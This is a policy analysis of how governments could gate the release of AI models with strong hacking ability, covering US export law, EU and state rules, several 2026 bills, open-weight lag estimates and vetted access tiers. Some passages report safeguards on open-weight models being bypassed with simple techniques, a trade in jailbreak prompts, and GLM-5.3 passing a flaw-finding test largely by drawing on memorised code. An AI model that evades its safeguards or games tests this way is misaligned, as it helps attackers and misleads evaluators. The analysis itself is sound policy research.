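Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic or political importance. Mark and Scher therefore think Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could run an approval system for AI.

The doctrine would be a serious problem for a permanent licensing system built on letters like the one in June. Congress wrote the 2018 act to control exports, and did not mention regulating which general-purpose software Americans may use. The government could reply that the act expressly covers emerging technologies and that judges usually give the executive more freedom on national security. This reply is reasonable for a control on foreign users, but much less convincing if the real purpose is to decide whether a model reaches the market at all.

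### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the June order cancelled, within two weeks of its issue. The company had built its legal software on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), it claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the models were informational materials and that no category on the export control list covered access to a model in the cloud.

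Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He therefore did not concede that he had lacked the power to impose the controls. Legion then dropped its case, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

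*Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore produced no ruling, much as changes in the encryption rules cut short the lawsuits of the 1990s. Commerce can send a similar letter at any time, and the next company to receive one will know little more about its rights than Anthropic did. A short restriction is especially hard to challenge because it may end before a court can hear the arguments.

### What the government could do today

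The table shows how far existing law supports the main steps that officials might want to take against an American developer.

| Step | Legal position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Require a licence to send unpublished weights abroad | Largely settled in the government's favour | Sending the file is an export |
| Stop a closed model's developer from serving foreign military intelligence | Arguable, with a good case for the government | Congress gave a separate power over such activities |
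| Keep exploit instructions from certain foreigners | Arguable | The answers may be controlled technology |
| Cut off every foreign user of a closed model | Arguable, but probably unlawful | Access does not seem to be a release |
| Stop the first publication of weights | Arguable, and would raise a free-speech challenge | The regulations exclude published software |
| Require a licence to share weights that are already public | Not possible under the current regulations | The same exclusion applies |
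| Require tests before any release, or keep a model from Americans | Needs a new statute | No existing law clearly gives this power |

The last row matters most for a release gate. Lutnick's letter restricted only foreigners, so a developer that verified its users' nationality could have complied and still sold the model throughout the United States.

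## What would a gate written into law look like?

European Union law lets officials take a model off the market, and members of the US Congress have proposed several versions of this power. The proposals differ mainly in who can stop a release and whether the model stays available during a dispute.

### Withdrawal in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model trained with less computing power if its capabilities are comparable. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

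The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to its hacking skill. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals with cyber offence more directly, as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. It covers models that could enable large and sophisticated attacks, by helping less skilled people carry them out or by increasing the damage skilled attackers can do. Signatories set their own risk tiers, defined by what a model can do, and promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

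A developer therefore needs no approval before release, but after release the Commission may, under Article 93, request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can examine a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it may accept binding commitments from the developer instead of ordering a withdrawal.

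In a dispute like the one over Fable 5, European officials would have a published procedure to follow, which American officials lacked in June. But the Act doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before the Commission may withdraw it.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All developers of covered models must publish a report on each new model at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

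SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release, but it makes a company's own gate partly enforceable, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its published framework. The developer can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 also covers cyberattacks less fully than biological ones. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It may therefore exclude a model that helps a human hacker shut down a power grid.

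New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar, except that developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban. Illinois has a related law, SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on this approach, in which developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

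### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal began in June as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required private verifiers to check the most powerful models. If a verifier found a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block its release, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

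The draft would also have stopped states from regulating model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that this provision made it harmful overall. Seven weeks later the draft's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower version as the FRONTIER Act. Bullock called this version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", as quoted by Trahan's office in *What They're Saying*.

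The July bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on larger developers. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor decides whether the company has reduced its catastrophic risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

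The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and require written findings, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. Without a renewal, the two orders together could keep a model off the market for about four and a half months. Each order would have to state what would end it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and violating one could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day.

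The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, fills the gap in California's law by including help with a "cyber weapon" in its definition of catastrophic risk. The bill does not define "cyber weapon", so courts or regulators would have to decide whether a working exploit is one when a penetration tester asks for it. The 2013 controls on hacking tools did include a definition, but it covered much of what defenders do.

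The harm must also come from a single incident. Suppose a model helped criminals carry out a thousand ransomware attacks costing $5 million each. The total damage would be $5 billion, but no single attack would come close to the $1 billion threshold. The Secretary's emergency power is therefore better suited to an attack on a power grid than to a general rise in cybercrime.

The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act as soon as such a risk exists, even if the attack might be years away. A court might read the definition more narrowly, since Congress presumably meant "imminent" to add something.

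Under this bill, Lutnick could still have taken Fable 5 offline on the same Friday in June, without advance notice if he thought the danger too urgent to wait. But he would have had to state a preliminary basis for the order and tell Anthropic what would end it. The 18-day shutdown would have fitted easily within a provisional order. The order might have been harder to defend, because the bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if it "is not publicly available", and Anthropic said weaker models could find the same flaws.

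It is unclear how that condition would apply to copies. If anyone can download a model that gives the same help, the help is arguably public. But a separate exclusion covers public information only if it is available from a source other than this kind of AI model. A developer could rely on the condition, and the government could respond by citing the limit on the exclusion.

The emergency power would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should discourage another improvised recall. But Commerce could argue that a letter about foreign military users, like the one in June, rests on different grounds.

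Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July bill would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised bill still lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

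### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

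The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

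Hashim argues that the draft bill could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. This seems right for the states, because the bill would prevent their courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. It is less clear for the federal government, which would gain an explicit but weak power to block domestic releases. The bill would also make it harder for officials to delay a release through pressure alone, as they did with GPT-5.6.

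After the June recall, Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. But a company that expects to be a defendant has an interest in making the government's case hard to prove. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. Anthropic later said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

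### Approval before release

Two stronger proposals followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would make the Trump administration's current practice official. Independent verifiers would assess the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system.

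The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, two Democrats and one Republican, released a discussion draft on 2 December. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

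The sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). That authority would begin almost at once, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start, by which time several new generations of models may have come out.

Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill. In September it was expected to require developers to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models and allow companies to challenge a block in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. If the final bill covered only those threats, it would not gate models by their hacking ability.

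### China's draft list and the Paris Call

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover installing restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, app or API. Lutnick's June letter did nearly the opposite by cutting off foreigners' access to models that stayed on American servers.

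The Chinese draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft might therefore give Beijing a legal way to delay the first release of a Chinese open-weight model, a power the US government largely lacks over American models. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but that most AI technology would remain free to export. The draft came while China was competing with the United States in technology, so commercial and strategic advantage may matter at least as much as safety.

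Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but the Call contains no gate. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China did not sign.

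### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger and measure | Who can stop a release | Consequence | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations or designation, then a risk assessment | European Commission, after release | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | Binding commitments or a challenge in EU courts |
| California and New York laws | 10²⁶ operations; more duties for large companies | Only the developer | Disclosure, incident reports and fines | None needed, since nothing is blocked |
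| FRONTIER Act, July version | 10²⁶ operations, then a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Suspension or restriction, including internal use | Expiry after 45 or 90 days, repair, or appeal |
| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model; independent assessment | New Commerce regulator | No release without approval | Approval |
| SAFE AI draft | Planned internal or external use; government tests | Commerce Secretary | Blocked release | Meeting federal standards |
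| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Order against release or use | Winning in court |
| China's draft list | Export of a listed technology | Chinese authorities | Export licence | Licence, or exemption for public technology |
| Paris Call | No common threshold | Only the developer | Voluntary testing and alerts | None needed |

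The EU and US laws use the computing power spent on training to decide which developers have to do the paperwork. That is sensible, because a developer knows the figure before training ends, but computing power is a poor basis for deciding which models are dangerous. Under the July FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power, some of those models would fall outside the act. Executive Order 14409 is unusual because it uses a test of cyber capability, though the test is secret.

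### Who should be able to say no?

A developer can stop its own release fastest and knows the most about the model, but it loses the most money by waiting. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. But the government has few people who can do the work. Third Way, which argues for mandatory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing.

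Private verifiers could add capacity, but developers would choose and pay them. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators could certify their own qualifications, and the government could not set standards for them. Bullock expects such auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price".

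FRONTIER deals with this better. Verifiers would need a licence and could lose it if a model they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored their warning about the problem. But the bill would also shield verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main penalty for a careless one would be losing its business. That might not be enough to deter a small firm with one very large client.

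None of these proposals gives a private verifier the final decision. Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary makes it, and must consult the department's new AI security official but can overrule them. A cabinet member can act within hours and answers to the president, which is useful in an emergency. But a Secretary could also favour or punish particular companies. Written findings make this harder to hide. The bill also requires the Secretary to use the government's published testing methods where relevant ones exist, though it doesn't require the government to publish any.

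### When the evaluator is late

A law that requires testing before release must also specify what happens if the tests are unfinished at the deadline. If the developer may release the model anyway, an understaffed agency will approve models by default, but if the developer must wait, the agency can block them by doing nothing.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint that takes the first approach. It concludes that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", and suggests that government testing might be faster than creating a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. But if each released four models a year and one team needed a month for each review, the twenty reviews would occupy almost two teams all year, and several models arriving in the same month would create a queue.

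MONITOR's approval requirement takes the second approach unless a deadline limits it. FRONTIER mostly avoids the problem, because developers can release models without waiting for an assessment, and emergency orders expire unless the Secretary acts again. This protects companies from a slow agency, but a dangerous model could come out before anyone outside its developer had finished testing it.

The best default probably depends on whether the release can be reversed. Officials could still have a closed model withdrawn, so its developer could release it once the deadline passed, perhaps only to vetted users at first. Publishing weights is permanent, so there is a stronger case for making the developer wait. But officials should then have to finish within a short extension or justify the delay to a judge.

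### Appeals

Under FRONTIER, an order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer can then ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and afterwards go to the federal district court in Washington and on to the appeals court there. Under Anthropic's draft, the government must win in court before the model is withdrawn.

A mistake under FRONTIER could cost a company weeks of revenue and leave its customers without a service, as the June recall did, whereas a mistake under Anthropic's draft could leave a dangerous model online for weeks during the legal dispute. A quick ruling would reduce either harm, but the judge will need time to understand the evidence, some of which may be classified.

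A compromise would let officials impose a short pause and require a court order to extend it. FRONTIER is close to this, except that the company has to start the court case. Automatic review by a judge before the provisional order expired would help smaller developers, who may not be able to afford to sue the department that regulates them. It would also produce the legal rulings that the 2026 cases did not.

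### Which rules cover open-weight models?

The secret White House framework exempts open-weight models, but the EU does not exempt the most powerful ones. Its AI Act spares many open-source developers some paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk. The same rule applies to a Chinese developer that puts its model on the European market. The Commission could order that developer to withdraw an open-weight model and fine it for refusing, but it could not recover the copies users had already downloaded.

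FRONTIER also covers open weights. Its definition of release includes making a model available for copying, and releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new risk assessment. A developer that had safely offered a model online for months would in that case have to publish a new report before or when it released the weights, and officials could order an extra assessment.

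For open weights, though, a report published on the day of release comes too late. The Secretary could suspend an upload planned for the next day, but only after learning about it and concluding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A rule that developers must notify officials a few weeks before publishing weights would allow time to decide whether to suspend the release, without requiring a licence for every open model.

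## How long does a gate keep a capability scarce?

During 2026, open-weight models reached new levels of cyber-offence capability about four to seven months after the best closed models did. A gate can't keep a capability scarce for longer than that, because attackers who can download an equivalent model no longer need the restricted one. The value of those months depends mainly on how fast people find and repair flaws in the meantime.

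### Measuring the lag

Two estimates from late 2026 seem to disagree about how far behind open-weight models are. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports the research group Epoch AI's figure for October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) puts the best open-weight model only about three months behind overall.

Epoch AI's figure comes from an index of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Those two models were six to seven months old by mid-October. But Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, according to noze's technical write-up *GLM-5.3*, so the lag at release was only four to five months.

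Raschka used an index of general ability and counted back from the day an open-weight model's weights were released to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December, 29 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, Claude Fable 5.1 had been out for 93 days.

The lags measured at release are about two months overall and four to five months in cybersecurity. These are better for judging a gate because they show how long a capability stayed scarce, while the longer figures show how old the best downloadable capability is today.

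Most of the remaining difference arises because some estimates measure general ability and others measure cyber ability. Raschka found Kimi K3 only 95 days behind in general ability when it came out in July. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2% in the British and American cyber assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Epoch AI's general index also shows a shorter lag than its cyber index. In May, it put the average general lag since January at four months.

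The length of the task seems to matter too. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short hacking tasks, but only matched one nearly seven months old on simulated networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

| Estimate | What it tested | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag when the weights came out |
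|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, December | Simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 5 months |
| Raschka, December | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months |

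The December result in the table comes from a new set of networks. On one of them, Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These samples are too small to show which model is better, but they are good evidence that the two are close.

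In July AISI warned that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Five months later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could take over Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did take it over, so its lead on that test had already lasted about three months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Martin, expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

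All these figures could be somewhat too low. Developers often have a model in-house before they release it, as Raschka notes, so a capability first appears earlier than the public record shows. Open-weight models may also do better on tests that their developers could have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones.

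### How a capability spreads

Rivals can reach the same level through their own research, and a gate in one country does not stop them. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). noze reports that Z.ai said it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from additional training. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. A developer that already has a strong general-purpose model may therefore need only a couple of months to make it much better at hacking.

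A rule against training models specifically for hacking would have covered GLM-5.3, had Z.ai been subject to it, but not Mythos Preview. Z.ai did impose a small gate of its own by giving selected security partners access first and promising to withhold the weights for two weeks, but it published them after 11 days.

Distillation is harder to measure because a developer that copies a rival's answers has reason to hide it. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accusation comes from a competitor, though Anthropic could see the traffic. It does not show how much of the three companies' progress came from the copied answers.

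A gate should slow distillation, since rivals can't easily collect answers from a model that only vetted partners can use. But it works only if every model of similar ability is restricted. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which scored similarly on several hacking tests. Rivals could still collect answers from GPT-5.5.

Theft of the model's weights would end a lead immediately, and a gate makes theft more tempting because the thief gets a capability nobody can buy. Unauthorised access is easier to get than the weights, as outsiders showed in April when they reached Mythos Preview.

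Criminals also sell stolen API keys, which let the buyer use someone else's account, and prompts for getting past safeguards. A developer can cancel a stolen key once it notices the misuse, so a stolen key gives attackers less reliable access than a downloaded model does. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, pointed out in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that attackers could now download GLM-5.2 and build their own versions of the tools they used to buy.

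Falling prices spread a capability further after it becomes available. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. The study tracked the cheapest way of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

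None of the five benchmarks tests hacking, but AISI's cost figures point the same way. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models' performance within a year.

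Better tools can also make up for a weaker model. The consultancy Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing models alone "materially understates the risk", because attackers also use scaffolding. Anyone can write or download scaffolding, and a gate on a model doesn't restrict it.

### Can weaker models do what Mythos did?

Several comparisons have found that weaker models can reproduce the flaws a Mythos-class model reported. Schneier cited one in which a smaller model caught up once the user supplied more scaffolding, and Anthropic made a similar argument about the Amazon jailbreak. Such results are useful for judging whether a particular disclosure is dangerous, but less useful for judging whether the weaker model could replace the stronger one.

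One reason is that confirming a known flaw is much easier than finding it. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw, and a model flags that function but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. If a researcher shows the model only the flawed function, the model looks excellent. If it has to search the whole program, it also produces about 500 false alarms. A fair comparison has to include safe code and count the false alarms.

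A model may also remember the answer to a test. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had drawn on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model could have compared the altered program with the original it remembered, but that method can't find a flaw that was already in the original. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so the problem affects the scores of both open and closed models.

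*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's main concern was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into partial exploits and combine those into a complete attack, not its ability to find flaws. Kimi K3 was still far from being able to do this in July, when it completed none of the exploits in ExploitBench.

By autumn, open-weight models could build complete attacks on some real software. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox's patch gap, the time between Mozilla publishing a security fix in the browser's source code and users receiving it. They gave the model up to 48 hours to work out the flaws from the fixes and build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and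 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The experiment is strong evidence about exploitation, because the model had to diagnose crashes and combine several flaws, including one that nobody had published. But the fixes showed it where to start. The researchers also spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, much of it on preparation that an amateur would find difficult. They spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios, but this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

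Anthropic now accepts that comparable models have arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) dates their arrival to about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying Z.ai's model as dangerous, but the Firefox experiment and Epoch AI's index support the main point.

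### What the delay is worth

Suppose defenders already have patches for a set of flaws, and half of the systems that are still exposed get repaired every h months. After W months the exposed share is 2^(−W/h), so a delay of W months protects

1 − 2^(−W/h)

of the systems. With h = 2, one month protects 29%, three months protect 65%, and six and a half months protect 89%. Each extra month protects fewer systems than the one before.

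Real patching times vary enormously. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2024 found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit. An older study from 2020 by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, *Prioritization to Prediction*, put the figure at 36 days for Windows computers and 369 days for network appliances. Putting these figures into the formula gives:

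| What needs patching | Time to fix half | Protected after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows computers | 36 days | 44% | 83% | 98% |
| Flaws already under attack | 55 days | 32% | 68% | 92% |
| Network appliances | 369 days | 6% | 16% | 31% |

A gate of a few months could therefore do a lot for ordinary computers and very little for network appliances.

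The formula underestimates how long the slowest systems stay unpatched. With a half-life of 55 days, only 1% of flaws should remain open after a year, but Verizon found about 8%. Some owners never patch, and some equipment no longer gets updates. A longer gate wouldn't help these systems, since they would be just as exposed when it ended.

It also assumes that the patches exist on the first day. If defenders find only a share f of the dangerous flaws, and need s months to find each one and write a patch, the protected share becomes

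f × (1 − 2^(−(W − s)/h))

for any W longer than s. Take h = 2 and s = 3. A gate of six and a half months then protects 70% of systems against the flaws that defenders found, and a gate of three months protects none. If defenders found only half of the flaws, the 70% falls to 35%. How quickly defenders find flaws may therefore matter more than a few extra weeks of restriction.

Finding many flaws at once can slow patching. After a wave of critical disclosures in October, Lambert pointed to reports that incident responders were strained (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). If the extra work doubled h from two months to four, 68% of systems would be protected after six and a half months, instead of 89%.

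The formula can also be too pessimistic, because a complete attack may need several flaws, and repairing any one of them can break it. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions all relied on the same unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make later attacks of this kind harder.

Programmers also keep writing new flaws, so there will always be more to fix. Once an open-weight model can turn a published fix into an exploit within a day or two, every later fix will give attackers a chance to strike systems that haven't yet installed it. A gate can only delay this, but the delay gives software makers some time to reorganise. Ament and colleagues recommend that they keep fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship, and then release them faster.

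A gate can delay attacks that need a frontier model, but it will have little effect on many attackers. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic criminals do well enough by exploiting years-old flaws and don't need to find new ones.

### When users simply switch

The useful window is the length of the gate or the time until an equivalent model is available elsewhere, whichever is shorter. The 13-day limit on GPT-5.6 was far shorter than the usual lead. With h = 2, it would have protected about 14% of systems, even if every patch had been ready on the first day. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 would protect 29%. Extending either gate would have helped, provided defenders could use the model in the meantime.

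If Anthropic was right that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the demonstrated exploit, shutting down Fable 5 could not have kept that exploit scarce, however long the shutdown lasted.

Observers can easily conclude too early that a gate no longer keeps a capability scarce. In June 2026, while officials were still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, GLM-5.2 appeared and won praise for matching Claude Opus 4.8 at working independently, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that restricting models like Mythos 5 no longer made sense. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the first to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks, did not come out until November.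 Uren was right about the trend but early by about five months, which a government could have used.

An official deciding whether to restrict a model should therefore compare its performance on complete attacks with that of the best alternatives, and repeat the comparison whenever a strong open-weight model comes out. General rankings would understate the gap, since Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by two months on Raschka's index but by about five on AISI's networks.

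When a closed model is gated, users can move to an equivalent closed model if one is on the market, and its developer can still watch for misuse. If an equivalent open-weight model is available, the gate sends some users to it, and no developer can stop them from misusing it. The model's built-in safeguards may not stop them either. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks.

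## Does restricted access help defenders or hurt them?

Restricted access has helped large organisations find and fix flaws in software they control. It has done less for open-source projects, whose maintainers now receive more reports than they can handle. Filters on public models stop many other defenders from using those models for security work.

### Who gets in

Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing. By May about 50 organisations were using Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws, and in June the company added roughly 150 more in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic said later rounds would favour providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

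OpenAI let in far more people. In April it planned to open its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed verification checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's terms still bar vetted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or running destructive or unauthorised tests.

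Anthropic took a similar step in October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's public models "block most cyber work" and that security professionals can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks. The last column of the table gives Claude Opus 5.5's results on CyScenarioBench, a set of attack tasks, as reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

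| Level | Who may apply | What it allows | Attack tasks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vetting | Anyone | Little security work | 50 |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, taking malware apart, confirming flaws | 46 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations with API or Enterprise accounts | Also authorised penetration testing | 0 |
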